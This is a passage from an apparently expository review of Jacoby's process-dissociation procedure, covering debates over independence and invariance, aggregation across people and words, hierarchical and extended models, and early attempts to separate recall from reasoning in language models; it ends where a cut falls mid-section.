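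Earlier experiments had given reasons to expect such correlations. Balota describes eight experiments by Jacoby and Dallas that compared recognition of studied words with the ability to identify a word flashed briefly on a screen. Some changes, such as having people solve an anagram of a word instead of just reading it, affected recognition but had little or no effect on identification, while repeating words, spacing out the repetitions, and using rarer words affected both. If rarity affects both a direct test and an indirect one, a list of common and rare words could well produce the mixture in the example above. Jacoby and Dallas explained the parallel effects differently, proposing that people rely partly on an automatic sense of familiarity when they recognize a word.

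Russo, Cullis and Parkin (1998), in *Consequences of violating the assumption of independence in the process dissociation procedure*, found a similar fall in *A* with a different task and manipulation. In three experiments, people attended either to the meaning of each word or to its physical appearance, and later filled in the missing letters of word fragments. Attending to meaning raised the estimate of *R* and lowered that of *A*, and the drop in *A* was smaller when people had less time to study.

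Toth, Reingold and Jacoby found in 1994 that this manipulation left *A* unchanged. *Level of processing and the process-dissociation procedure* describes two failed attempts to get the same result with word stems. Deeper processing again lowered the estimate of *A*. A floor effect explained part of the fall, but not all of it. After deep processing, people made so few exclusion errors that *E* was close to zero, which forces the estimate of *A* toward zero too.

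### How large an error can correlated words cause?

*In defense of functional independence* (Jacoby, Toth and Begg, 1997) disputed Curran and Hintzman's explanation. It argued that even extremely high correlations across words would have trivial effects on the estimates, and that these effects would not differ between conditions.

The formula for aggregation bias shows when this is plausible. In the stem-completion experiment on divided attention, Jacoby and colleagues report averages of *R* = 0.25 and *A* = 0.47 under full attention. Suppose *R* and *A* were perfectly correlated across words, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimate of *A* would then be too low by only 0.01/0.75, or 0.013. With standard deviations of 0.2, the error would be 0.053. For the estimate to be 0.1 too low, both standard deviations would have to be about 0.27, nearly as large as in the list of very easy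 and very hard words.

A high correlation therefore causes a large error only if the words also differ a great deal or recollection is common. At *R* = 0.6, standard deviations of 0.2 and a perfect correlation produce an error of 0.1. Differences between words could account for a modest fall in *A*, especially after long or deep study, but a large fall at moderate levels of recollection probably has another cause.

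### Producing a word first and checking it afterwards

Jacoby and colleagues suspected that the studies with falling estimates had broken the conditions under which the procedure works, mainly because of the strategy participants used. The instructions ask people to use the stem as a cue for recalling a studied word, which researchers call direct retrieval. But people can instead use a generate-recognize strategy, in which they think of any word that fits the stem and check whether they recognize it from the list before writing it down.

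Suppose the studied word comes to mind automatically for 60% of stems, and people then recognize half of those words. In the inclusion test they write all the words that came to mind, so *I* is 0.60. In the exclusion test they hold back the half they recognize, so *E* is 0.30. The equations give *R* = 0.30 and *A* = 0.30/0.70 = 0.43.

If people study the words for longer and recognize 80% of those that come to mind instead of 50%, *I* is still 0.60, but *E* falls to 0.12. The estimate of *R* rises to 0.48 and the estimate of *A* drops to 0.12/0.52 = 0.23, even though the same 60% of words come to mind. Curran and Hintzman found this pattern, and it can occur without any differences between words.

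Someone using this strategy recollects only words that the automatic process has already supplied, so the strategy makes the two processes dependent. Both sides could therefore accept that the processes were dependent in the experiments where the estimates fell. They disagreed about whether the dependence came from the strategy, in which case better instructions could remove it, or from the words, in which case they could not.

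Jacoby later tested his explanation in three experiments. When the conditions encouraged direct retrieval, changing people's attention or study time affected recollection but left the automatic estimate roughly constant. When the conditions encouraged a generate-recognize strategy, the paradoxical falls in the automatic estimate returned. This is good evidence that strategy can cause the falls, because he could produce them by changing how people did the task.

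The estimates can be wrong even when people seem to be using direct retrieval. *Evidence for a generate-recognize model of episodic influences* reports that the procedure underestimated automatic influences when people had thought about the meaning of the words, even where the data lacked the usual signature of a generate-recognize strategy. It attributes this to people being particularly likely to become aware that they have seen such words before. A processing tree built on the generate-recognize strategy fitted both these results and earlier ones that researchers had usually taken as support for independence, so the earlier results can't show which account is right.

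### Independence for one person and one word

The exchange continued through 1997, with two more papers by Curran and Hintzman and one by Jacoby and Shrout. According to Moran and Goshen-Gottstein, Jacoby and Shrout replied that the processes had to be independent only for a given person tested on a given word. Suppose one person could take a test on "elastic" many times, each time with the same memory of the list. Independence would then mean that the automatic process supplied the word as often when recollection succeeded as when it failed. This definition still allows some words to be easier than others for both processes.

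Nobody can run this experiment on people, because each test changes the memory that the next one would measure. Independence at this level can still fail, for example if a participant's alertness rises and falls during a session and affects both processes at once.

Jacoby and Shrout accepted that correlations across words could in principle bias the estimates, but they blamed pooling rather than the assumption of independence. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein reply that the equations still hold only for one person and one word, while researchers apply them to a list of words. The error is the same size whether it is attributed to pooling or to a failure of independence. In the example of easy and hard words, the processes are independent for each word, yet the equations give 0.375 when the correct value is 0.60.

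### Why a constant estimate proves less than it seems to

Jacoby and his colleagues took a constant *A* as evidence that the two processes are independent, while their critics took a falling *A* as evidence against independence. Hirshman had two main reasons for denying that a constant *A* is a proper test of independence.

One of his reasons is arithmetical. People who remember a list better tend to complete more stems with studied words in the inclusion test (*I*) and fewer in the exclusion test (*E*). This raises *R*, so both the top and the bottom of the fraction *A* = *E*/(1 − *R*) shrink, and *A* may hardly change. For example, *I* = 0.60 and *E* = 0.30 give *R* = 0.30 and *A* = 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. With *I* = 0.75 and *E* = 0.20, *R* rises to 0.55, but *A* is 0.20/0.45 = 0.44.

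His other main argument is that the processes could be dependent even if *A* doesn't fall. Curran and Hintzman's prediction that *A* would fall relied on both dependence and some additional assumptions. If the prediction fails, one of those assumptions could be false instead, as in the earlier example where longer study strengthened the automatic process by just enough to hide the error.

Hirshman granted that a constant *A* gives the procedure some general support, but he argued that a model can produce useful measurements even if one of its assumptions is false. His example is a standard model of recognition memory, which assumes that the strength of studied words varies as much as that of new words. Other tests have clearly shown that this assumption is false, yet the model often measures accuracy well.

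"Independence" also has two meanings here. The equations require statistical independence, the sense used so far. Processes are functionally independent if an experimenter can change one without changing the other. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein illustrate the difference with two wine tasters, Rob and Fiona, who rate wines without consulting each other. Both prefer mature wines, so their ratings are correlated. But Rob likes a warm room and Fiona a cool one, so turning on the air conditioning raises her ratings and lowers his, while the correlation remains. Similarly, dividing people's attention could affect only recollection, and the two processes could still tend to succeed on the same words.

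A direct test would compare a model that assumes independence with one that includes an extra number, *B*, for the overlap. Hirshman notes that the basic procedure can't support this test because it produces only two scores, *I* and *E*, and the larger model has three unknowns, *R*, *A* and *B*. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.20 fit both *R* = 0.60, *A* = 0.60, *B* = 0.40 and *R* = 0.60, *A* = 0.50, *B* = 0.30, but the processes are independent only in the second case. Without a further assumption, the two scores only set limits on *A*. Adding a second condition doesn't help by itself, since it brings two more scores and up to three more unknowns.

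### Two other fixed relations

Researchers can also replace independence with a different fixed relation between the processes. Under exclusivity, the processes never both succeed on the same item, so *B* is zero. Under redundancy, which Joordens and Merikle proposed in 1993, only some familiar items are recollected, but every recollected item is also familiar, so *B* equals *R*.

Exclusivity and redundancy both leave *R* equal to *I* − *E*, but they change the formula for *A*. If *I* is 0.80 and *E* is 0.20, *A* is 0.20 under exclusivity, 0.50 under independence and 0.80 under redundancy.

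The choice can also change what an experiment appears to show. In the study of divided attention, the estimates under independence were *R* = 0.25 and *A* = 0.47 with full attention, and *R* = 0.00 and *A* = 0.46 with divided attention. Working back from these averages gives scores of about *I* = 0.60 and *E* = 0.35 with full attention, and 0.46 for both with divided attention. Under the three relations, those scores lead to the following interpretations.

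| Relation | Overlap | Formula for *A* | *A*, full attention | *A*, divided attention |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Exclusivity | 0 | *E* | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Independence | *RA* | *E*/(1 − *R*) | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Redundancy | *R* | *I* | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The four scores imply that dividing attention strengthens the automatic process if we assume exclusivity, weakens it if we assume redundancy, and doesn't change it if we assume independence. They don't favor any of these conclusions over the others.

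When people recollect nothing, as seems to have happened with divided attention, there is no overlap to misjudge, so all three formulas give 0.46. If dividing attention left the automatic process unchanged, *A* must also have been about 0.46 with full attention, and only the independence formula gives an estimate close to that. As support, Jacoby and colleagues cite indirect memory tests, which show a similar contrast between affected and unaffected memory. This is a reasonable case for independence in this experiment, but it depends on the evidence from those tests, which conscious memory can also affect.

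Exclusivity has the least support of the three relations. According to *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory*, which covers studies of electrical activity in the brain, exclusivity predicts that the neural signs of familiarity and recollection should not occur together, and the weight of the evidence has long been against it. Redundancy is harder to dismiss because it describes exactly what happens when people use a generate-recognize strategy. It may therefore be the right relation for some participants or instructions but not for others.

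### Estimating the correlation instead of assuming it

Later researchers found ways to estimate from the data how closely the two processes are related. *A hierarchical process-dissociation model* (Rouder, Lu and colleagues, 2008) does this for word-stem completion. In the model, each person has a general tendency to recollect and another toward automatic completions, and each word has its own pair of tendencies. For each process, the model adds the person's tendency to the word's and converts the sum into a probability. This gives a value of *R* and of *A* for every combination of person and word, without pooling people or words.

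Each participant sees a given word only a few times at most, which is too little data to estimate the two processes separately for each pairing of person and word. The model instead treats people and words as samples from larger populations and estimates everything together. It allows the two processes to be correlated across people and across words, so a word that is easy to recollect may also come to mind easily. It still assumes that the processes are independent for a given person and word, so it would fail if something like momentary alertness affected both.

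According to Moran and Goshen-Gottstein, Rouder and colleagues found that words with higher recollection also had higher automatic activation, but people with better recollection had no greater tendency toward automatic completions. On this evidence, Curran and Hintzman were right that the processes are correlated across words. Calculating separate estimates for each participant, a common precaution, therefore removes the differences between people but leaves the differences between words, which matter more.

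Moran and Goshen-Gottstein looked for the same correlation in recognition memory, using data from two experiments by Wixted and Mickes with 30 and 32 people. Each person judged 128 studied words and 128 new ones and rated their confidence on a 20-point scale. For each word they called old, they also said whether they remembered studying it, just knew it was old, or were guessing. Even after the researchers merged the 20 confidence levels into four, each person supplied 14 independent numbers, enough for the kind of test Hirshman had called for.

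The researchers compared two versions of a model in which people add a recollection signal to a familiarity signal. The simpler version has eight unknowns for each person and assumes that the signals are uncorrelated across words and that familiarity varies equally for studied and new words. The other version has ten unknowns and drops both assumptions. Using this second version, they estimated the correlation between recollection and familiarity at 0.43 in one experiment and 0.58 in the other. When they fitted the model to simulated data with a known correlation, their estimates were about 0.08 too low, so the real correlations may be higher.

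Two standard criteria for choosing between models gave opposite results. The larger model scored better on the criterion that penalizes extra unknowns less, and the simpler model scored better on the stricter one. To decide between them, Moran and Goshen-Gottstein generated artificial data from the simpler model and checked how often the larger model's advantage in fit was as big as it had been on the real data. This test rejected the simpler model for 20 of the 30 people in one experiment and 25 of the 32 in the other.

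When the researchers dropped both assumptions, the measure of how well recollection distinguishes studied words from new ones roughly doubled, from 0.71 to 1.39 in one experiment and from 0.81 to 1.63 in the other. The same measure for familiarity fell from 1.70 to 1.22 and from 1.59 to 1.25. Because they dropped both assumptions at once, these changes don't show the effect of assuming independence alone. The changes also depend on the model. In the model Yonelinas favors, recollection alone determines the response, so the familiarity of a recollected word doesn't affect the answers and researchers can't use them to estimate the correlation between the two processes.

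A correlation of about 0.5 could arise without one process feeding the other, because the words in these experiments differed in length and abstractness, and people may have stored some of them better. Moran and Goshen-Gottstein found no consistent correlation across people, and Rouder and colleagues had earlier found none with word stems. But the question is still open, because *Assessing single- and dual-process accounts of recognition memory using hierarchical Bayesian models* reports that estimates of recollection and familiarity varied together across both words and people.

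Statistical models that avoid pooling have also given reason to doubt that recollection and familiarity can be separated. Pratte and Rouder (2012) ran three recognition experiments with manipulations that should have affected the two as differently as possible. When they analyzed the results without pooling, they found no evidence of separate processes. This doesn't show that there is only one process, but some earlier separations may have come from averaging over different people and words.

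### When pooling is safe

Hierarchical models need specialized software and more data than many studies collect, so researchers still often pool data across people. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, show that pooling can give the right averages for a processing tree, however much people differ. If the tree correctly describes every individual, it is enough that no probability occurs more than once on any path through the tree and that the probabilities sharing a path are independent of one another across people.

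The basic tree for process dissociation always meets the condition on repeated probabilities, because its longest path to a studied word, (1 − *R*)*A*, contains each term only once. Whether *R* and *A* are unrelated across people depends on the data, but for this tree they only need to be uncorrelated. This seems to hold in the studies that found no correlation across people. The same mathematics applies to pooling over words, where the evidence for a correlation is stronger.

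If two probabilities on a path are correlated and have the same variance, pooling changes the probability of the path by the correlation times that variance. Erdfelder and colleagues calculate that with a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.15, the change is only about 0.011. They also simulated thousands of combinations of settings for a different tree, which describes how people recall pairs of related words. The errors were negligible in practice unless the standard deviations exceeded 0.15. They cite Singmann and colleagues, who compared pooled, individual and hierarchical estimates across 164 published data sets with 13,956 participants and found differences of less than 0.04 on average.

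For process dissociation, this reassurance depends on how common recollection is. Estimating *A* means dividing the probability of the path by 1 − *R*, which magnifies any error in that probability. An error of 0.011 in the path becomes an error in *A* of 0.015 when the average *R* is 0.25, 0.028 when it is 0.6, and 0.11 when it is 0.9. Pooling is therefore least reliable for *A* when people recollect nearly everything, because the estimate then comes from the few items they failed to recollect.

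The reported uncertainty can also be wrong even when the averages are accurate. Standard tests on pooled data treat everyone as identical, so they underestimate how much the results could vary. In one set of simulations by Erdfelder and colleagues, with 100 people and standard deviations of 0.20, a test that should have rejected a correct model 5% of the time rejected it more than half the time. Analyzing each person separately and averaging the results is not always better, because estimates from a few responses each can all err in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that error.

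## What else does the method assume, and has it held up?

The estimate of the controlled process assumes invariance, meaning that each process is equally strong in both tests, but it doesn't assume independence. People might search their memory more carefully when they need a studied word than when they need to avoid one. Subtracting *E* from *I* would then no longer give *R*, and the error would carry over to *A*.

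### Why two scores can't test invariance

Without invariance, each test has its own *R* and its own *A*, so there are four unknowns but only two scores. For example, *I* = 0.80 and *E* = 0.30 fit *R* = 0.50 and *A* = 0.60 in both tests, but they also fit *A* = 0.50 in both tests with *R* = 0.60 in the inclusion test and 0.40 in the exclusion test. The basic equations, which assume invariance, have as many unknowns as scores. They can therefore fit almost any result perfectly, so the fit doesn't show whether invariance holds.

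Experiments on sequence learning show how misleading a violated assumption could be. Participants press the matching key whenever one of six squares on a screen changes color, and the changes tend to follow a hidden sequence. Afterwards they try to produce a sequence that resembles the hidden one in the inclusion test, and one that differs from it in the exclusion test. Wilkinson and Shanks suggested in 2004 that people may use simple patterns in the exclusion test, such as pressing the keys from left to right, without drawing on what they know about the hidden sequence.

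Suppose someone consciously knows 60% of the steps in the sequence and has no automatic knowledge of it. For the other steps they guess among five keys and are right 20% of the time, so *I* is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68. In the exclusion test they ignore what they know and follow a pattern that matches the sequence only at the chance rate, so *E* is 0.20. The equations give *R* = 0.48 and *A* = 0.20/0.52 = 0.38. Since 0.38 is almost twice the chance rate, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the person has automatic knowledge of the sequence.

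Barth (2019), in *Measuring Implicit and Explicit Sequence Learning*, reports three experiments that tested for this problem by telling participants some steps of the sequence after training. Even with extensive practice, participants did not fully use their conscious knowledge in the exclusion test, so the controlled process was weaker there than in the inclusion test, as Wilkinson and Shanks had suspected.

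### Testing invariance with more data

In *The invariance assumption in process-dissociation models*, Klauer, Dittrich and colleagues (2015) extended the procedure to estimate the processes separately in each condition. They did this for the Stroop task, cued recall and Payne's weapon task, which uses faces, guns and tools. According to Barth, they found that the controlled process violated invariance in all three.

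The weapon task shows how such an extension works. Two kinds of face and two kinds of object give four rates of correct responses. Researchers usually estimate four numbers from them, an *R* and an *A* for each kind of face. This assumes people are equally good at recognizing guns and tools. Without that assumption, each combination of face and object needs its own *R*, so there are six unknowns, four *R*s and two *A*s.

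Klauer and colleagues therefore varied the rewards for correct "gun" and "tool" responses. They assumed that rewards would change people's bias toward one response (*A*) but not their ability to identify the object (*R*). Using two reward schemes doubled the number of observed rates to eight, enough to estimate four values of *R* and four of *A*. The results suggested that the race of the face affected how well people identified the object, not only which response they favored when identification failed.

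*The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification* (Laukenmann, 2023) used the same logic but varied the proportion of guns, from 30% in one block of trials to 70% in another. Participants in one study had to ignore the faces, while one group in a second study was told to use race as a cue.

| Estimates of *R* | Black face, gun | Black face, tool | White face, gun | White face, tool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
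| Disregard the faces | .31 | .20 | .32 | .22 |
| Use race as a cue | .40 | .24 | .28 | .31 |

When people ignored the faces, they identified guns better than tools by about the same amount after either face. Race changed this difference only when people used it deliberately. Laukenmann suggests that some participants in earlier experiments may have used race without being told to, which could explain why those experiments disagree.

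The usual analysis assumes that *R* is the same for guns and tools. It differs in both rows, but the resulting error can be small. If *R* is .30 for guns and .20 for tools, and the true values of *A* are .60 after Black faces and .50 after White ones, the usual analysis gives .63 and .53. Both estimates are too high, but the difference between them, which measures racial bias, stays at about .10.

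### Moral dilemmas and the option to skip

Research on moral judgment offers another test. In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. A person who refuses may be following a norm against killing or may prefer to do nothing. The CNI model, which Gawronski and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses four versions of each dilemma to separate these reasons.

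| | Consequences favor acting | Consequences favor not acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm forbids acting** | The two conflict | Both favor not acting |
| **Norm calls for acting** | Both favor acting | The two conflict |

In one dilemma, a doctor can produce a vaccine only by infecting 100 people, who will all die. The vaccine will save either about 500 lives or about 100. In the versions where following the norm requires acting, someone else already plans to use the vaccine, and the doctor can veto the plan.

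*C* is the probability that consequences determine the answer. If they don't, norms determine it with probability *N*. If neither does, the person favors inaction with probability *I*, which is unrelated to the inclusion score. When consequences and norms both favor acting, for example, the probability of acting is:

*C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*)

The separation can change how an experiment is interpreted. Greene and colleagues reported in 2008 that a demanding second task interfered selectively with judgments based on consequences, but they used only dilemmas in which following the norm meant doing nothing. Using all four versions, Gawronski and colleagues found that the only effect of a second task was to increase the preference for inaction.

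The model assumes one value of *C* for all four versions and one value of *N* for both kinds of norm. Baron and Goodwin objected that a norm against harming people is stronger than a norm for stopping someone else. They also pointed out that overruling a colleague has its own consequences, such as hurt feelings and weaker lines of authority.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, in *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, tested the assumption by letting participants skip a dilemma if they were undecided. With two answers, each version gives one independent rate, because the two rates add up to 1. A third answer gives two independent rates per version, or eight across the four versions, which is enough to estimate four values of *C*, two of *N*, one of *I*, and *S*, the probability of skipping when neither consequences nor norms determine the answer.

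The first experiment analyzed 486 people, each of whom judged 40 dilemmas. *N* was 0.16 higher when the norm called for acting than when it forbade it (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27), the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin's argument implied. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that mentioning a veto may hint that the plan is wrong. *C* was close to zero in the version where consequences favored letting someone else's plan go ahead, and 0.10 to 0.14 higher in the other three. To follow the consequences in that version, participants had to call a veto unacceptable, and the double negative may have discouraged that answer.

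The extension replaces one assumption with another, that skipping is equally likely in all four versions of a dilemma when neither consequences nor norms have decided the answer. A second experiment, with 1,040 people, checked this. The extended model fitted better than one that let *S* vary but held *C* and *N* constant. The researchers also told some participants that people typically skip at most 10% of dilemmas and told others that they skip at least 25%. The two groups skipped 3.9% and 12.8% of dilemmas, respectively, and *S* was the only parameter that reliably differed between them. This supports the interpretation of *S*, although the extended model did not fully capture how much people differed.

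### How much do the violations matter?

Gawronski and colleagues replied to Baron and Goodwin in 2020. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's view, they successfully addressed the criticisms about the order of the dilemmas and the meaning of the parameters, but not all of the others. The model's defenders can make a better argument from the new data, in which the versions with and without invariance produced similar average estimates and similar correlations with other traits. In both versions, for instance, people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy were less sensitive to both consequences and norms.

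Defenders of process dissociation argue more broadly from its record. Balota acknowledges that invariance is a strong assumption, but argues that the procedure has been consistently useful in tasks very different from the ones Jacoby started with. In *Invariance in Automatic Influences of Memory* (1998), Jacoby treated the assumptions as a matter of experimental design, as in his experiments on direct retrieval.

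The similar results for moral dilemmas are good evidence that those conclusions are safe. The procedure's record is weaker evidence, because most past studies used designs that could not have revealed a violation. In the sequence-learning example, the same kind of violation makes an automatic influence appear where none exists. Researchers can find out how much a violation matters only by collecting the extra data.

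### Is the automatic process automatic?

Calling a process automatic implies that it works the same way no matter how much attention people pay. Dodson and Johnson (1996), in *Some Problems With the Process-Dissociation Approach to Memory*, tested this with recognition memory, where the automatic process is familiarity. They varied the test's ratio of old words that people should accept to old words that they should reject. They also had some people take the test while doing something else. Both changes affected the estimate of familiarity.

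In the 1993 word-stem experiment, where the automatic estimate stayed constant, people divided their attention while studying the words, not while taking the test. An influence could form without much attention but still depend on attention when people use it.

The equations treat recollection as all or nothing. In their second experiment, Dodson and Johnson varied how similar the two kinds of old words were and found that people sometimes remember a word but attribute it to the wrong source. Suppose people recollect 60% of the words they read but wrongly remember hearing a sixth of these, and find half of the rest familiar. In an inclusion test, where they should accept any old word, *I* is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80. In an exclusion test, where they should accept only words they heard, *E* is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30.

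These scores are the same as in the first example of a violation, so the equations again give *R* = 0.50 and *A* = 0.60. The equations count errors of conscious memory as an automatic influence. Dodson and Johnson considered their results consistent with the source-monitoring framework, in which people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, such as how detailed it is.

### Two ways to correct for guessing

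Changing the mix of test words may also make people more or less willing to say "old", so researchers need to separate this willingness from memory. They can use either the guessing tree of Buchner and colleagues, described earlier, or the signal-detection model that Yonelinas and Jacoby preferred.

In this model, the familiarity of new words follows a bell curve, and studying words moves their curve upward by *d*′ standard deviations. People accept any word whose familiarity exceeds a threshold *c*, measured from the midpoint between the two curves. If Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*, familiarity leads people to accept Φ(−*d*′/2 − *c*) of the new words and Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) of the studied ones. For studied words, the two scores are:

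*I* = *R* + (1 − *R*)Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*ᵢ)

*E* = (1 − *R*)Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*ₑ)

The rates for new words supply two more equations, so there are four equations for the four unknowns, *R*, *d*′ and the two thresholds.

For the averages given earlier from Yonelinas's data, the tree gives *R* = .61 and *A* = .28, while the signal-detection model gives *R* = .57 and *d*′ = 0.78. Familiarity has no single probability in the signal-detection model, because it would lead people to accept 46% of studied words in the inclusion test but only 33% in the exclusion test, where they were more cautious. These percentages include words that would have seemed familiar even if they hadn't been studied, so they aren't directly comparable with the tree's .28.

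Buchner and colleagues tested their correction by changing people's willingness to say "old". They varied the proportion of new words, rewarded one answer more than the other, or told people how likely a word was to be old. A successful correction should leave the estimates of memory unchanged, and theirs came closer to this than the original equations did. Yonelinas and Jacoby found that the signal-detection model did slightly better on the same data. But they did not regard this comparison as a strong test, because the changes might also have affected recollection. Their stronger evidence came from the confidence ratings described earlier, which the tree could not explain.

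### Which process acts first?

The two trees described earlier differ in which process determines the answer when the two conflict. Even if control always does, it could start before or after the automatic process.

Suppose the object in the weapon task is a gun. If control acts first, people answer correctly when it succeeds, or when it fails and their bias happens to favor "gun":

*R* + (1 − *R*)*A*

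If the automatic process acts first, it suggests "gun" with probability *A*, and people are right whether or not control intervenes. It suggests "tool" with probability 1 − *A*, and people are right only if control overrides it:

*A* + (1 − *A*)*R*

Both expressions equal *R* + *A* − *RA*. The trees also give matching expressions when the object is a tool, so they predict exactly the same responses. Gutkin and Heck (2025), in *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables*, point out that no amount of response data alone can distinguish them. They think the choice matters because the two accounts suggest different ways to reduce racial bias.

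Response times can help distinguish the two accounts. If an automatic response comes first and control sometimes overrides it, responses should be fastest when control doesn't intervene, slower when the controlled response matches the automatic one, and slowest when control has to reverse it. If something instead determines at the start of each trial which process will respond, controlled responses should be equally slow whether or not the bias favors a different response.

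Laukenmann and colleagues compared four such accounts on eight existing data sets from the weapon task. The account in which both processes run in parallel and the one in which people guess after control fails both fitted badly. The other two fitted well, and the one in which people may correct an initial automatic response did better on most of the data sets. These results concern quick decisions about pictures, and the order of the processes could be different when people recollect words.

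### Could one process produce the whole pattern?

The equations always return an *R* and an *A*, even if there is only one process. In 1995, Ratcliff, Van Zandt and McKoon applied process dissociation to data from a single-process model of memory. According to Barth's summary, the estimates seemed to show two distinct processes making different contributions.

For example, suppose each studied word has a single memory strength. A word above a lower threshold comes to mind when people see its stem. If it is also above a higher threshold, they are sure it was on the list. They write every word above the lower threshold in the inclusion test, but in the exclusion test they leave out those above the higher one.

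| | Above lower threshold (*I*) | Above higher threshold | Between thresholds (*E*) | Estimated *R* | Estimated *A* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short study | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Long study | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If strength follows a bell curve, the second row could arise because longer study made the words stronger and people needed less strength to feel sure. The results would look like a large effect on recollection and none on the automatic process, the pattern Jacoby and his colleagues took as support for two processes.

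State-trace analysis tests for a single process without assuming a particular curve or particular thresholds. The researcher plots performance on one task against performance on another, with one point for each experimental condition. If a single underlying quantity drives both tasks, and more of it never lowers performance on either, no condition can be higher than another on one task and lower on the other, so the points form a line that may bend but never turns downward.

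For example, suppose a change in instructions raises accuracy from 50% to 80% on one task and from 50% to only 52% on another. A single quantity could produce this difference if accuracy on the second task barely changes over that range of the quantity, though psychologists often treat such a difference as a sign of two processes. If another condition then gave 70% on the first task and 65% on the second, one quantity could not explain all the results, because this condition is worse than the 80% condition on the first task but better on the second.

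Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are There Two Processes in Reasoning?*, applied an extension of this method to experiments in which people judge the same arguments in two ways, by whether the conclusion necessarily follows and by whether it is plausible given the premises. Many dual-process theories link the first judgment to deliberate reasoning and the second to intuition. Stephens and colleagues compared models with one or two underlying quantities against three sets of data. They rejected every model they could test except one, which had a single quantity, the strength of the argument, and a separate threshold for each judgment.

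A supporter of dual-process theories can reply that asking whether a conclusion necessarily follows doesn't ensure deliberate reasoning. Both judgments could mix the two processes, just as Jacoby held that no memory test measures only one. Two processes that rise and fall together across an experiment's conditions would also leave the points on a single line. Some dual-process models are so flexible that these data could not have ruled them out. The theories could therefore still be true, but these replies aren't evidence for a second process, and the recognition experiments by Pratte and Rouder didn't provide any either.

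Better support for two processes comes from experiments where the same kind of influence has opposite effects. Balota describes a 1989 experiment by Jacoby and Whitehouse, in which another word appeared just before each word in a recognition test. When the two words were the same and the first appeared too briefly for people to notice, they were more likely to mistake a new word for one they had studied. When the first word stayed visible for half a second, they were less likely to make that mistake, apparently because they knew why the test word felt familiar. If only familiarity mattered, the longer exposure should have caused more errors. A theory with a single memory strength could still explain the reversal if people raised their threshold for recognizing a word after noticing the first one. The remaining disagreement would be about whether that adjustment counts as a second process.

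## Can process dissociation be run on a language model?

If we treat recall as the automatic process and reasoning as the controlled one, any problem familiar to the model can serve as an inclusion test, because recall and reasoning both lead to the right answer. For an exclusion test, a researcher can tell the model not to use what it remembers, or change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

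No published study appears to have carried out the full procedure on recall and reasoning in a model, which means running both tests on the same problems, estimating *R* and *A*, and checking the assumptions. Several have done parts of it.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) used an instruction of this kind with questions about software. They collected 1,318 questions about 134 open-source Java projects from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on 482 of them. Language models then graded each answer from 1 to 10 against the one the original asker had accepted.

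Some of the models' answers repeated the accepted ones almost word for word, which suggests that the accepted answers were in their training data. The researchers therefore gave Claude tools for searching each project's code and told it to rely only on what the tools returned. On questions that were really about the project, it scored 6.11 under this restriction, 6.95 with the same tools and permission to use its own knowledge, and 6.54 with its own knowledge but no tools.

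The size of the drop from 6.95 to 6.11 is uncertain because the grading seems to have differed. The 6.95 is the average of 6.45 from Claude and 7.45 from GPT-4o, while the runs with the instruction apparently had only one grader. The drop could therefore be 0.34 or 1.34, depending on which model graded those runs.

A bigger problem is that the remembered answer is still correct. A model gets a high grade whether it ignores the instruction and copies the accepted answer or follows the instruction and works out the same answer from the code. In Jacoby's exclusion test, people who use the studied word make a visible error. Here the grades don't distinguish the two cases, so they can't be used to calculate an exclusion score.

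Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date could create a real conflict. If a researcher tells a model to answer as if it were 2015 and asks who leads a country that has since changed leaders, naming the current leader would be an error. But the model would also have to recall the 2015 leader from memory, so *R* would measure how well it selects memories by date rather than how much it reasons.

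### Can models hold back an automatic response?

An exclusion instruction works only if the model can follow it. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, tested a similar ability with the flanker task, in which the correct response depends on the middle letter of a string such as "B B C B B". When the surrounding letters favored a different response, six open models of various sizes answered 40–60% correctly, compared with 93–96% for people.

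Models that wrote out their reasoning did much better. Llama 3.1 8B answered 94.4% of the matching strings and 47.1% of the conflicting ones correctly. A version further trained on reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, got 97.7% and 91.0%, though it wrote hundreds of tokens for a task that takes people about half a second.

The two kinds of string serve as an inclusion test and an exclusion test. If every error was the response that the surrounding letters favored, the equations give estimates from these scores. The estimates depend on which process has priority.

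| | *R*, control first | *A*, control first | *R*, automatic first | *A*, automatic first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .42 | .90 | .89 | .47 |
| Version that writes out its reasoning | .89 | .80 | .98 | .07 |

If control comes first, the reasoning version has much more control and only a slightly weaker automatic response. If the automatic process comes first, the reasoning version has slightly more control and almost no automatic response. The accuracy scores are consistent with both readings. Also, the automatic process here is a response to letters in the prompt, not recall of training text.

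Even so, the low scores are a reason for caution with exclusion tests that rely on instructions. A model might be able to solve a problem but fail to withhold the remembered answer. A low *R* would then reflect poor control over its responses rather than poor reasoning.

De Langis and colleagues also gave the models a card-sorting task in which the rule changed without warning. The models sorted 12–52% of the cards correctly, compared with 77% for healthy adults. But they rarely kept following the old rule. They mostly failed to learn any rule, so this task reveals little about their ability to suppress a response.

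### Altering a problem so that the old answer is wrong

Altering the problem doesn't require the model to follow a special instruction. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of well-known problems. A researcher then changes a number in each problem so that the old answer is wrong, and the model gives the old answer on 15% of the altered versions.

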